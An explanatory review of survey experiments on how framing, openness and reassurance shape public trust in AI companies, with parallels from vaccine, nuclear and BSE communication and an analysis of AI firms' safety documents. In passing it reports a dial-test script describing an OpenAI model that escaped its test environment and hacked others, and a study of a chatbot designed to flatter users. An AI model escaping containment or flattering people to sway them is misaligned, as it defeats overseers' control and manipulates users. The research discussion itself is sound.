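Surveys measure how much people trust AI companies, but not what would change their minds. To find that out, researchers run survey experiments, in which they randomly give people different texts and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the texts are assigned at random, a large difference in the answers probably comes from the texts. Many of these experiments test framing, which means stressing some aspects of a subject over others. For example, accurate articles about AI in cancer diagnosis and AI in surveillance can leave readers with very different opinions of AI.

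### Good news and bad news about AI

Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025) surveyed 3,165 Americans in May 2024. One group read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI would improve health care, work, public safety and education. Another read an article of similar length about the harm AI could do in the same areas. A control group read only a short definition of AI, which the other two groups also saw.

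The article about risks changed people's opinions more than the article about benefits did. On a seven-point scale, the benefits article raised support for developing AI by 0.24 points, and the risks article lowered it by 0.67. Palm and colleagues report the same two figures for another question, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks, so one pair may be a copying error. But people's expectations for jobs, health care and other parts of life followed the same pattern, rising by 0.40 after the benefits article and falling by 0.80 after the risks article.

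Bad news increased demand for federal regulation of AI by 0.21 and made people less confident that science solves more problems than it creates. Good news did not reduce demand for regulation and had no effect on confidence in science. A company that responds to calls for regulation by talking about medical breakthroughs may therefore make people slightly more favorable toward AI without reducing their support for regulation.

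This looks like Slovic's asymmetry between good and bad news, but other explanations are possible. The researchers did not check whether the two articles were equally persuasive. They also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on an article, but could not do the same for the control group, which had no article to read. The remaining readers were probably more patient than the control group, and patient people may have different views on AI.

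The length of a message also seems to matter. Palm and colleagues contrast their results with an experiment by Bingaman and colleagues (2021) that used single-sentence messages. Support for AI development was 59% after a positive sentence, 58% after no message and 55% after a negative one. A company slogan about safety would probably have as little effect.

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, tested messages on a single issue, AI's effect on the environment. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific, a paid survey site. The positive text explained how AI could cut energy use in buildings, and the negative text compared AI's possible electricity use with that of whole countries. On a scale from −100 to 100, the positive text raised people's belief that AI would be good for the environment by about 21 points,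 and the negative text lowered it by about 29.

Views on regulation changed much less. In Brodeur and colleagues' experiment, positive messages lowered support for regulating AI companies by an average of only 4.2 points on the 200-point scale, which was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The fall was significant only when the text cited a news article (6.0 points), and only in a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in the predicted direction alone and is easier to pass. A two-sided test would have put that result just outside the 5% level. The abstract reports that positive messages lowered support for regulation, which would contradict Palm and colleagues, but the results of the two experiments hardly conflict. Both provide little evidence that good news about AI weakens the wish to regulate it.

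People who read the bad news about electricity also expected AI to be worse for humanity, by 10.5 points, and planned to use chatbots less. The good news changed neither, although it made people more interested in AI-controlled thermostats and more willing to subsidise AI in heating and cooling systems. Brodeur and colleagues point out that their positive text was about buildings, while the negative one was about AI in general. If that explains the difference, readers responded sensibly, since better thermostats are little evidence about AI as a whole. A developer that passes a test in one area should likewise expect people to stay worried about the others.

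It made almost no difference whether the text cited a scientist or a journalist. This seems to conflict with the first section's argument that people judge a claim by its speaker, but the two versions differed by only a few words, and neither speaker had an obvious stake in the answer. An AI company does have a stake, and Brodeur and colleagues did not test the same good news coming from a company.

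### What people reward in an AI company

In February 2024, Prissé, Mussagulova and Ho (2025), in *Transparency and Public Communication Foster Trust in AI Companies*, asked 600 people in Singapore to rate how much they trusted fictional AI companies. Each description listed five facts about the company, each in a good, middling or bad version, which makes 243 possible companies. Each participant rated 40 of them, and the researchers set aside the first 13 ratings as practice.

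| Feature | Bad version | Good version | Rise in rating, bad to good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Gives no explanation of how its AI works | Gives full explanations | 1.82 |
| Benevolence | Has no vision of how society will benefit and ignores customers' feedback | Has such a vision and uses the feedback | 1.52 |
| Standards | Follows its own rules | Follows international industry standards | 0.62 |
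| Reliability | AI works in standard settings | AI also works in a variety of complex settings | 0.14 |
| Data | Small amount of public data | Small amount of data designed for the task | 0.02 |

Prissé and colleagues do not state the endpoints of their rating scale, so the size of these effects is hard to judge. Their estimates imply that a company with the bad version of every feature would score about 2.9 and one with the good version of every feature about 7.0. Full explanations account for 44% of that gap and reliability for 3%. In a second task, people chose between companies that each had one good feature and were middling in the rest. They preferred the company with full explanations to the one with more reliable technology 80% of the time.

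This result doesn't show that people are indifferent to whether AI works, because "reliability" here meant the range of settings an AI could handle, and even the less reliable version worked in standard ones. None of the descriptions mentioned an AI that had hurt someone or failed a safety test. Prissé and colleagues think participants assumed the technology would be good enough for their own needs.

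A bigger concern is that people gave companies credit for explanations that the descriptions did not include. The descriptions also did not say that the explanations were understandable or showed the AI to be safe, and a full explanation could even reveal that a system is dangerous. Companies could also easily appear benevolent by envisioning their technology's benefits for society, which any marketing department can do. A company that did this but ignored its customers still scored 0.69 points higher than one that ignored its customers and envisioned no such benefits.

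A company could gain trust by appearing open, even if its performance has not earned that trust. For example, a developer might publish a 200-page report on a new model that describes a serious flaw on page 140. If most people heard only that the company had published a full report, they would trust it more, even though the flaw is a reason for distrust. The reassurance would be overstated although the company had hidden nothing.

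The participants may not have been naive. Prissé and colleagues suggest that people plan to follow the judgement of others, whom they expect to examine the technology. A company with something to hide would presumably want to avoid that scrutiny. This reasoning holds if experts can check the explanations and the public hears what they find, but not if unsafe companies publish as much as safe ones.

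The experiment also made openness easier to believe than usual, because participants were told as fact that a company gave full explanations, whereas a real company makes that claim about itself. The participants came from Telegram groups for people who take part in experiments and averaged 32 years old, so the exact figures may not hold for Singapore, let alone other countries.

### When telling people more lowers their trust

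Nobody in the Singapore experiment read an explanation, but when people do see a disclosure, they often become less trusting. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) tested labels that told news readers how journalists had used AI, and reports that detailed labels lowered readers' trust even though they came closer to what readers said they wanted. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites 13 experiments by Schilke and Reimann (2025), in which people who disclosed that they had used AI were trusted less as a result.

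These experiments studied people who use AI in their work, whereas an AI company isn't admitting to anything when it says that it makes AI. The experiments don't refute the Singapore results, but they suggest that people can approve of openness in principle and still dislike what it reveals. A developer that publishes failed tests should be prepared for trust to fall at first.

Lower trust may be the right response to a disclosure, but it matters more whether people become better at deciding when to trust. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) comes close to measuring this for people who ask chatbots about their health. Trust averaged 2.73 among the 384 participants who saw a structured explanation of the risks and 3.13 among the 116 who did not, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. (One standard deviation is roughly the typical distance of an answer from the average.) But participants who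 saw the explanation felt no more confident than the others about when to rely on a chatbot.

The explanation seems to have made people more suspicious in general, without helping them tell which answers deserved suspicion. They may have improved at this without feeling more confident. To find out, researchers would have to show people good and bad medical answers and count how often they accepted the good ones.

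People's stated trust can also change more than their behaviour. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), participants discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot designed to flatter them. A basic label saying it was an AI had no detectable effect. Labels warning about the flattery lowered trust slightly, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but had limited effect on how much the chatbot's advice influenced people. A company that added such a label could truthfully say it had warned its users, even though they would be nearly as easy to influence as before.

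### News of advances, and of scientists agreeing

AI companies announce new abilities far more often than new safety measures. *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust* (Nikolova and Angrisani, 2025) examines how people respond to news of new abilities. In spring 2024, 1,491 members of an American probability panel each read three short reports, about language, medicine and romantic relationships. Half read about advances in AI and half about other scientific advances in the same fields. After each report, they rated how much they trusted the advance.

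They trusted the AI advances less in every field. The gap was 0.23 standard deviations in medicine, 0.75 in language and 1.22 in relationships. The gap in medicine was small even though mistakes there can kill people. Nikolova and Angrisani suggest that possible benefits, such as better diagnosis, make people optimistic.

The relationships reports were poorly matched, though. One described an AI chatbot that people can have a romance with, and the other described a finding about brain chemistry and love. People could accept the finding and dislike the chatbot without having any special distrust of AI. The medical reports were better matched, since one described AI that detects cervical cancer and the other a possible treatment for ovarian cancer, and there the gap was small. Everyone also read about some advance, so the experiment cannot show whether news about AI raised or lowered trust.

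Nikolova and Angrisani then estimated how much of each gap people's feelings and beliefs about the advance explained. Fear mattered most for language, excitement for medicine, and the expected benefit to humanity for relationships. How well people thought they understood the advance explained little in any field and almost nothing in medicine, which is further evidence against the deficit model. The estimates are tentative, however, because people rated their trust and their feelings at the same time, so distrust could have caused the fear.

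Another approach is to tell people that scientists agree. According to the gateway belief model, learning that experts agree changes people's own beliefs, which makes them more willing to support action. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) describes two experiments based on this model. Consensus messages made people think that scientists agreed more, which was associated with more favourable beliefs and more hope, and these were associated with greater support for AI research. The path through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists work together effectively, and the path through hope was stronger among those who thought they do.

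An indirect effect like this can exist without any overall increase in readers' support, so it doesn't show that such messages would win over the public. The messages were also about AI for good causes, which many scientists can agree on. But researchers disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is, so a company that claimed a scientific consensus on the safety of its models would be making it up.

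### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some AI executives have warned that AI could cause human extinction. Critics reply that these warnings help the companies by drawing attention away from harms their products already cause, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested for this effect in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants saw five headlines with short summaries about extinction, present harms or benefits, while a control group saw none.

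The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe regardless of which headlines they had seen.

The title is stronger than the results justify. In the second experiment, people who read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, as the critics would predict. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for the large number of tests (p = 0.051). The third, larger experiment found a small difference in the opposite direction, which could easily be due to chance. On balance, the evidence is against a sizeable distraction effect, at least on individual readers.

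The critics could still be right about the effect on institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, notes that the results do not show how extinction warnings affect funding or regulators' attention. A minister has limited time for AI, and time spent on extinction risk can't be spent on biased hiring software, even if the public worries about both.

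### Which warnings people find convincing

Groups that campaign for AI regulation also test messages, and their results show developers which risks the public takes seriously. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans to find out which of 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, would make people sign a petition or contact their representative. In each of 15 rounds, respondents saw four messages and picked the most and the least compelling.

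Messages about jobs did best, followed by messages about children. Extinction came last overall and did badly in every age group, though 18- to 24-year-olds ranked it fourth of the six. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate to a danger nobody has experienced, but acknowledge that they have no direct evidence that either applies to AI.

The method measures only how messages compare with one another. Someone could find the extinction message believable and still choose the one about their child every time. Each theme also has only three messages, so one bad message can greatly lower the theme's average. Mental health scored poorly largely because of one message about an AI therapist. Without it, the theme would have averaged zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as best and as worst about equally often.

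Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) seems to be evidence for the opposite. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. Engagious, a research firm, ran two rounds with conservative and liberal men and women, in July and August 2026. The first script used warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as a reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not.

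For the second round, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a real incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked others. Most participants had not heard about it, and many were horrified. Catastrophic risks that had sounded like scaremongering in July now seemed plausible to them.

Engagious credits the incident, but the script had also changed. The second version admitted that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced an argument that AI makes people stupid with one that AI is dehumanising. Nobody randomly assigned people to the two scripts, so the August groups could also have been easier to persuade from the start. To isolate the incident's effect, researchers would have to randomly assign people to the same script with or without the incident.

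Both tests also come from people with a cause. Trippenbach and colleagues work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, and they want to mobilise the public behind AI regulation. Their interests don't explain all their results, since they take extinction seriously and still found it the weakest theme. Engagious doesn't name its client or say how many people took part, but it gives as its main finding that there is "a compelling narrative in support of safety guardrails". Participants mostly disbelieved the optimistic script it tested, but Engagious describes that script as full of weak arguments, so a better-written case for AI might have been more convincing.

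The two results conflict less than they seem to. Trippenbach and colleagues tested which messages would make people act, while Engagious tested whether people believed a risk was real. The July script relied on authority and failed with conservatives. In both tests, people responded better to messages that described something they could picture.

People who are willing to listen for longer can also change their minds about extinction without a new incident. At a Harvard event that included a talk and a two-sided conversation, the audience's median estimate of the risk from advanced AI "developed unimpeded" rose from 50% to 70%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Those who knew least beforehand tended to change their estimates most. But these people had chosen to attend, and half of them already put the risk at 50% or more, so their responses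 are weak evidence of how the general public would react.

If concrete events make warnings more believable, they may make reassurance more believable too. A story about a safeguard that blocked a dangerous request could persuade more people than a general promise of safety. It could also mislead them, because one success does not show how many other dangerous requests got through. None of these experiments tested such a story.

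### How close the experiments come to a real safety claim

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, come closest to testing what people think of safety evaluations. They mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that it "thinks", changes people's views of it. In their study, 718 Americans read several pages about AI with or without such language, and the wording made little difference. Another 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks, including an article that compared AI's potential power to that of nuclear weapons.

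Afterwards, those 97 people were less confident that testing can prevent harm from AI. The researchers calculated that the data were about 37 times as likely if confidence had changed as if it had not. But the questions about testing were different before and after the reading, and everyone got them in the same order. If the later questions tended to produce more doubtful answers, confidence would appear to fall even if the articles had no effect. Hou and colleagues also did not compare this change with the change among people who read the neutral texts. There is stronger evidence that the articles made people more negative about AI's impact on society, because that question was the same both times.

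Even taken at face value, the result concerns testing in general and an alarming text. A developer needs to know how people respond when it describes its own tests, and whether the description makes them more confident than the tests justify. Few experiments appear to have examined real developers' safety statements. Some describe safeguards such as regulation or outside audits, and a later section covers them, but describing a safeguard in an experiment is different from a real company claiming to have one.

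Most of the experiments also measured opinions within minutes of a single message. The whole session took 38 minutes on average in Hou and colleagues' experiment and about four minutes in Nikolova and Angrisani's. Some effects may fade by the following week, while small ones could add up if people hear the same thing every day. Outside an experiment, people also hear a company's claim alongside its critics' replies, and Palm and colleagues note that few studies have tested positive and negative messages about AI against each other.

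A more useful experiment could use a real summary of a safety evaluation. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the company's own wording, the same wording with the evaluation's limits added, or an independent assessor's account. They would then ask participants what the evaluation had shown, for example whether it covered long conversations or languages other than English, and ask again a few weeks later. The best version would be the one that readers understood most accurately, even if another version made people trust the company more.

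## Candid and reassuring messages in medicine, energy and food safety

Researchers have tested whether speakers gain or lose by admitting a safety measure's limits in far more experiments about vaccines than about AI. Whenever a vaccine has side effects, a health authority that mentions them may put people off, but one that plays them down may lose credibility later. Governments have faced similar choices over nuclear power and contaminated food.

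### Candour about a vaccine's drawbacks

*Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines* (Petersen, Bor and colleagues, 2021) reports experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. Some participants read open messages that described neutral, favourable or unfavourable facts about a vaccine. Others read vague, reassuring messages that played down the drawbacks. The researchers then compared how willing people were to take the vaccine and how much they trusted the health authorities.

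Being open about the vaccine's drawbacks made people less willing to take it but more trusting of the authorities. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take it, and it also lowered trust and encouraged conspiracy theories.

In Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects*, Petersen explains that people who notice vagueness suspect that someone is misleading them. He adds that officials can discuss a known side effect with people who hesitate because of it, for example by comparing it with the danger of the disease. Someone who suspects a cover-up is harder to persuade, because the officials may seem to be part of it.

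With 13,000 participants, the study could reliably detect even small differences between messages, so the direction of these results is more certain than their practical importance. Petersen also expects openness to help authorities the next time they need people to get vaccinated. That is plausible, but testing it would require following the same people into the next epidemic.

The extra trust seems deserved, because an authority that volunteers information about side effects gives people some evidence that it would also admit a more serious problem.

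### Texts that inform and texts that persuade

Officials often write to persuade. In *Transparent communication of evidence does not undermine public trust in evidence*, Kerr, Schneider and colleagues (2022) rewrote persuasive official texts to inform readers instead. The new versions gave both benefits and risks, described how uncertain the figures were and how good the evidence was, and corrected common misconceptions in advance.

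The first trial took place in April 2021 with British adults under 50 who had not yet received a COVID-19 vaccine. The persuasive text, from the National Health Service website, called the vaccines "safe and effective" and listed minor side effects without their frequency. The balanced text presented vaccination as the reader's own choice. It included the results of a typical clinical trial, the frequency of common side effects and the fact that nobody yet knew how long immunity would last.

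Among the 1,959 people who read one of these texts, trust in the text averaged 5.39 on a seven-point scale for the balanced version and 5.28 for the persuasive one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Willingness to get vaccinated did not differ either.

In the second trial, 1,034 British adults read about building a new nuclear power station. The persuasive text came from government policy documents. This time readers trusted the balanced text more than the persuasive one (4.92 against 4.70), and they also trusted its unnamed producers more (4.63 against 4.35). These differences are small, at 0.17 and 0.20 standard deviations.

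People's earlier opinions probably explain why the two trials differed. In both, people who began neutral or opposed trusted the balanced text and its producers more, while most supporters trusted both versions about equally. Opponents also mentally argued less with the balanced text. Most people in the vaccine trial already thought the vaccines were safe and effective, so the average hid the effect on those who were neutral or opposed. Opinion on nuclear power was more evenly divided. Only the strongest vaccine supporters, about 14% of the sample, found the persuasive text slightly more trustworthy, and they trusted both texts a great deal.

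In the nuclear trial, though, people who read the persuasive text trusted it less than others trusted the balanced text, but they supported the new power station more. Kerr and colleagues had no group that read nothing, so it is unclear whether the persuasive text raised support or the balanced one lowered it. Either way, an organisation that cares only about getting its project approved has a reason to prefer the persuasive text, even though people trust it less.

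The balanced texts differed from the persuasive ones in several ways, and the trials cannot show which differences mattered. The main measures were trust, anger and mental counter-arguing, and a reader can trust a text but still misjudge the risk. The trials therefore show that candour need not reduce trust, but not that it makes trust better calibrated.

### Uncertainty in numbers and in words

Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested several ways of being candid about the uncertainty in a figure, in four experiments with 4,249 people in Britain. For one text, some readers saw only that 1,484,000 people were unemployed. Others also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group read that there was some uncertainty and the number could be somewhat higher or lower.

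*The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* (Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues, 2023) repeated the comparison early in the pandemic with 10,519 people in 12 countries. In the text used, about 17% of infected people in their seventies needed hospital care, with a range of 10% to 34%. The table shows how much trust changed, in standard deviations, compared with giving the figure alone.

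| Experiments | Trust in | With a range | With a sentence in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| van der Bles and colleagues, four combined | The number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| | Its source | −0.03 | −0.21 |
| Kerr and colleagues, 12 countries | The number | −0.11 | −0.19 |
| | Its source | −0.04 | −0.09 |

It is reasonable to trust a number less on learning that it is uncertain, but trusting its source less would punish honesty. Giving the uncertainty as a range barely reduced trust in the source. Describing it in words did reduce that trust, perhaps because people had to guess how large the uncertainty was. At least for numbers, candour seems to do little damage to trust in the source, but no form of uncertainty made people trust the source more than the bare figure did.

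Giving a range may do little harm to trust partly because people hardly take it in. Adding a range usually made a figure seem more uncertain, but when van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled its width, readers' sense of the uncertainty did not clearly change. In a second experiment for the 2023 paper, some of the 2,309 British participants read a forecast of 591 COVID-19 deaths a day, with a range from 371 to 1,081. They thought the forecast was no more uncertain than did people who had seen only the 591 figure. Their trust held up, but they apparently hadn't taken in the warning. A company could publish a very wide range, keep its reputation for honesty and leave many readers as confident as before.

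Adding the single word "estimated" to a figure had even less effect, and did not make the figure seem less certain. The researchers also worked with BBC News to show visitors to its website different versions of a real article. Some versions gave an unemployment rate of 3.9%, some "an estimated 3.9%", and some the estimate with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Only the range made the figure seem more uncertain than the plain version did, and neither addition changed trust in the number or the statisticians. The experiment tested people reading real news, but the 1,531 readers had chosen to take part and about three-quarters were men.

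An official may also doubt the quality of the evidence behind a figure, and studies conflict on how admitting this affects trust. Gretton and Mastroianni (2025), in *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, describe a study in which college students trusted cancer researchers more when the researchers pointed out the limits of their own work. When others repeated the study in shopping malls, readers found the journalist more credible, but not the scientist. In a German study, a scientist lost trust by calling an estimate of the prevalence of long COVID "of limited significance".

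Ratcliff (2024) also found a drawback to cautious wording. People who read a cautiously worded news article about a COVID-19 vaccine trusted the scientists and the reporting less than people who read a confident one, and they were less inclined to get vaccinated. The effect depended partly on whether readers wanted to know about scientific uncertainty.

Officials can also exaggerate uncertainty. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) replaced its public statement that there was no scientific evidence of a link between vaccines and autism with one that stressed uncertainty. According to LISAvienna, a life-science organisation in Vienna, researchers tested both statements on 2,989 American adults. Those who read the new one thought side effects were more likely and were less willing to get vaccinated. The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication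 fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) adds that small changes in wording can also affect trust in the authorities.

The statement that expressed more doubt was less accurate here, because scientists had already settled the question. Being candid includes saying where the evidence is strong. An AI developer would also mislead people if it answered every safety question with "nobody knows" when its tests had settled some of them.

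### British beef and BSE

All of these experiments were short, and none shows what happens to a reassurance over several years. The British government's statements about beef do.

Bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", is a fatal brain disease of cattle that vets first identified in Britain in 1986. At the time, nobody knew whether people could catch it from beef. According to The Telegraph, officials assumed that it could not spread to humans, and they feared that an "irrational" public response would destroy the beef industry. Times Higher Education's *'Too secret...too late'* reports that a government epidemiologist had expected no more than 17,000 to 20,000 cases in cattle, but there were eventually about ten times as many.

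The British government banned cattle brains and other organs that might carry BSE from human food, although the health department had worried that a ban would cause a scare, The Independent reported. The chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, then assured the public that beef was safe. He believed this only because slaughterhouses were removing the parts that might be infective, but he did not explain that to the public. The public inquiry later criticised him for giving false reassurance, The Telegraph reported.

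So beef was probably safe if slaughterhouses did the job properly, but most listeners never heard that condition and had no reason to ask whether it was met. The inquiry also found that officials often seemed to be acting to calm the public rather than because the science had changed. According to Times Higher Education's *Following that Whitehall herd instinct*, this sent the wrong message to the people who had to enforce the new rules. The campaign to reassure the public may therefore have weakened the safeguard it relied on.

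From 1990, BSE spread to other animals, which raised concern that humans could catch it too, as The Caterer's *Conservatives misjudged risks of BSE* explains. Officials did not tell the public that the scientific view had changed. They kept saying that beef was safe, sometimes without qualification, to counter alarming press stories. Acheson's successor, Sir Kenneth Calman, said it was safe in 1993 and 1995 without making sure that his words matched his own assessment of the risk. Stephen Dorrell, the health secretary, said there was "no conceivable risk from beef". He later admitted that this was a mistake, BBC News' *Ministers 'misled' public on BSE* (2000) reports.

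On 20 March 1996, Dorrell announced that ten young people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, and that it was probably linked to BSE.

The judge Lord Phillips led a public inquiry into BSE for two and a half years and reported in October 2000. The inquiry concluded that the government had not lied, because it believed the risk was remote. However, the government had been preoccupied with preventing an "alarmist over-reaction", and its campaign of reassurance was a mistake, according to *Whitehall condemned over BSE*. The Los Angeles Times article *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says* describes the approach as a policy of "sedation". The Infected Blood Inquiry reproduces a passage of the report that attributes the public's feeling of betrayal partly to the earlier impression that humans could not catch BSE. The BSE inquiry also found that people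 had lost confidence in what the government said about risk.

It recommended that expert committees not water down their risk assessments for fear of alarming people, and that governments take precautions before they are certain of the danger, The Independent reported. A Canadian experiment slightly supports this advice. Gretton and Mastroianni report that people trusted the government marginally more when it described an invented microbe in tap water as a potential risk and recommended precautions.

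A single case cannot show how people would have reacted if ministers had been candid. Beef sales might have collapsed in 1990. Many people would still have been furious in 1996 whatever ministers had said earlier, because people had caught a fatal disease from their food.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* (Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues, 2022) separated the effect of the earlier reassurance from that of the bad news. The researchers showed 328 British adults a government announcement about how well COVID-19 vaccines worked, written in either certain or uncertain terms, then gave everyone conflicting information. People who had read the certain version lost more trust in the government. They also lost more of their willingness to get vaccinated, by 0.34 standard deviations. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, the uncertain announcement did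 not necessarily lower trust at the start.

Warning people that advice may change can help too. In another experiment that Gretton and Mastroianni describe, reminders that COVID-19 guidance had changed did less damage to experts' credibility if people had first read that change is normal and a sign of scientific progress. But in a Spanish study of a fictional flu outbreak, the health ministry lost trust by expressing uncertainty, even when it added that nobody ever has perfect knowledge of a health risk.

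### How much applies to AI developers

Most of the speakers in these studies were public bodies, such as health authorities and statistical offices, which gave them an advantage over AI developers, who sell the products they describe. The BBC's readers rated the statisticians' trustworthiness at 5.28 out of 7, while most Americans in Quinnipiac's poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

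An experiment about the side effects of an acne medicine suggests that the effect of giving a range instead of a single figure depends on who is speaking. Speakers generally seemed less credible when they gave a range. According to Gretton and Mastroianni, a narrow range did not hurt a local doctor's credibility, but the same was not true of a drug company. AI developers resemble the drug company more than the doctor, so they should not assume they can publish ranges without losing credibility.

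It is less clear whether an AI company would gain trust by admitting drawbacks, as the health authorities did. People may dismiss an admission as a public relations tactic, or they may find it more convincing than a health authority's because they expected the company to hide its problems. The vaccine studies cannot show which reaction is more common.

Numerical ranges also cover only a small part of what developers don't know. Suppose testers try 1,000 times to get dangerous instructions out of a model and never succeed. If those attempts were independent and typical of real ones, the true success rate would be below about 0.3%, with 95% confidence. But a determined attacker will look for methods the testers did not try, and the 0.3% limit does not apply to those. Vaccine trials have a similar weakness, since later patients may differ from those in the trial, but patients are not trying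 to make the vaccine fail. Developers are often most unsure whether their tests resemble real use, and the studies of that kind of doubt gave mixed results.

Candour could reduce trust even more when experts disagree. Gretton and Mastroianni report that people trusted scientists less after reading that researchers disagreed about whether red meat causes cancer, and AI researchers disagree about much larger risks. Agreeing publicly might not help either. In a study of environmental policy, strong agreement among experts increased support among people who trusted scientists but reduced it among people who did not, possibly because it looked like collusion. A joint safety statement by rival AI companies could have the same effect on people who already distrust them.

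Some of the other findings may apply more strongly to AI. Balanced texts did best with people who began neutral or opposed, and most Americans in Gallup's survey were neutral about AI or thought it harmful. If the British results carry over, few Americans would prefer a persuasive text about AI, as enthusiasts did with the vaccine text. Balanced texts would have less of an advantage in countries where most people already think well of AI.

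An unqualified safety claim about an AI model is also more likely than one about a vaccine to end in the kind of reversal that Batteux and colleagues tested. A vaccine stays the same from month to month, but an AI developer may replace its model several times a year, and an attack that fails today may succeed after someone publishes a new technique.

BSE is probably the closest parallel to AI. The disease was too new to have a long record, and officials had an industry to protect. Many AI safety claims depend on a condition, as Acheson's did. If a company calls a model safe because it monitors users for misuse, the claim holds only while the monitoring works. The company may sincerely believe that it does, but British ministers also believed their reassurances and were still accused of betrayal.

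Candour about vaccines and candour about AI can also harm different people. When openness puts someone off a vaccine that works, that person may fall ill, so health officials can have a decent motive for leaving things out. When it puts someone off a chatbot, the company often loses most, though the person may miss some useful help. AI developers therefore have less excuse for vague reassurance but more to gain from persuasion, and the nuclear trial suggests that persuasion can win support even while it reduces trust.

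Developers also publish a new account of the risks with each major model, and Gretton and Mastroianni know of no research on how people respond to repeated messages about uncertainty. People might come to rely on a company that reports its failures every time. They might also stop noticing the failures and become overconfident, even though the company is candid.

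## AI companies' safety documents compared with the evidence

The vaccine and energy experiments tested texts that researchers had chosen or rewritten. *What is Safety?* (De, Lima and Zou, 2026) instead examined what AI developers publish, analysing 75 documents from the websites of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It covered these companies because their chatbots, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, are among the most widely used.

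### Shared responsibility, unclear accountability

The researchers used Google to search each company's website for any of seven words, including "safety", "harm", "trust" and "accountability". They collected 25 results per company, leaving out duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors, and finished by July 2025. The collection contained 38 blog-style updates, 28 opinion pieces and nine help or research documents.

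The researchers read the documents using critical discourse analysis, which examines how language gives power and legitimacy to the people using it. Two of them drew up labels for passages, such as "developer responsibility" and "enforcement limitations", and tested them separately on the same documents until the labels were clear. One of the two then labelled the whole collection, and the team looked for patterns, including what the companies had left out.

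De and colleagues found that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic spread responsibility among their own safety teams, outside experts, governments and users. Google, for example, calls responsible AI "a collective effort" that involves regulators and citizens as well as developers. Accountability, which the researchers define as the obligation to explain and justify harm that has happened, remains unclear. Google describes helping to shape "responsible governance, accountability, and regulation", but De and colleagues could not tell from this who would face consequences if its AI hurt someone.

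This matters for trust because a company can only break a promise that is fairly specific, and almost any conduct is compatible with a statement like "We take safety seriously."

The close reading by De and colleagues can show what the companies wrote and what they left vague. Anyone can check the quotations, since the researchers published their documents and labels. The researchers did not examine whether the companies test their models well or whether readers come away too confident. They also acknowledge that their interpretation is one of several possible and does not generalise.

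The documents were found by searching for words like "responsibility", which skews the collection toward texts that discuss responsibility a lot. The collection also mixes documents from different years, and one page calls GPT-4, released in 2023, OpenAI's latest model. Few of the documents were technical, so the study is better evidence about companies' blogs than about the long reports in which they publish test results.

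Some of the passages also have an innocent reading. Courts and legislators largely decide who pays for harm, so a blog post could hardly settle that. De and colleagues argue that by stressing how unpredictable AI is, the companies gave themselves room to fail, but OpenAI's statement that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab" is also true. Judging whether such a statement is candid or an excuse requires comparing what the company wrote with what it knew.

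### Four ways to overstate safety

A safety document can make readers overconfident by basing a broad claim on a narrow test, treating a lack of observed harm as proof of safety, describing a process as if it were a result, or omitting worrying information. Most of the examples here come from Anthropic's documents because the company has let outsiders publish detailed reviews of them. A company that allowed no reviews could have worse documents without anyone finding out.

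In February 2026, Anthropic argued in a risk report that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. It based this partly on a survey of how its staff used the models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk. The sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic's argument also omitted the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

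METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests. But the claim was overstated, because the evidence in the report was too weak to support it. Readers of the February report also had little chance of checking it themselves. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the report relied substantially on evidence that Anthropic had not published.

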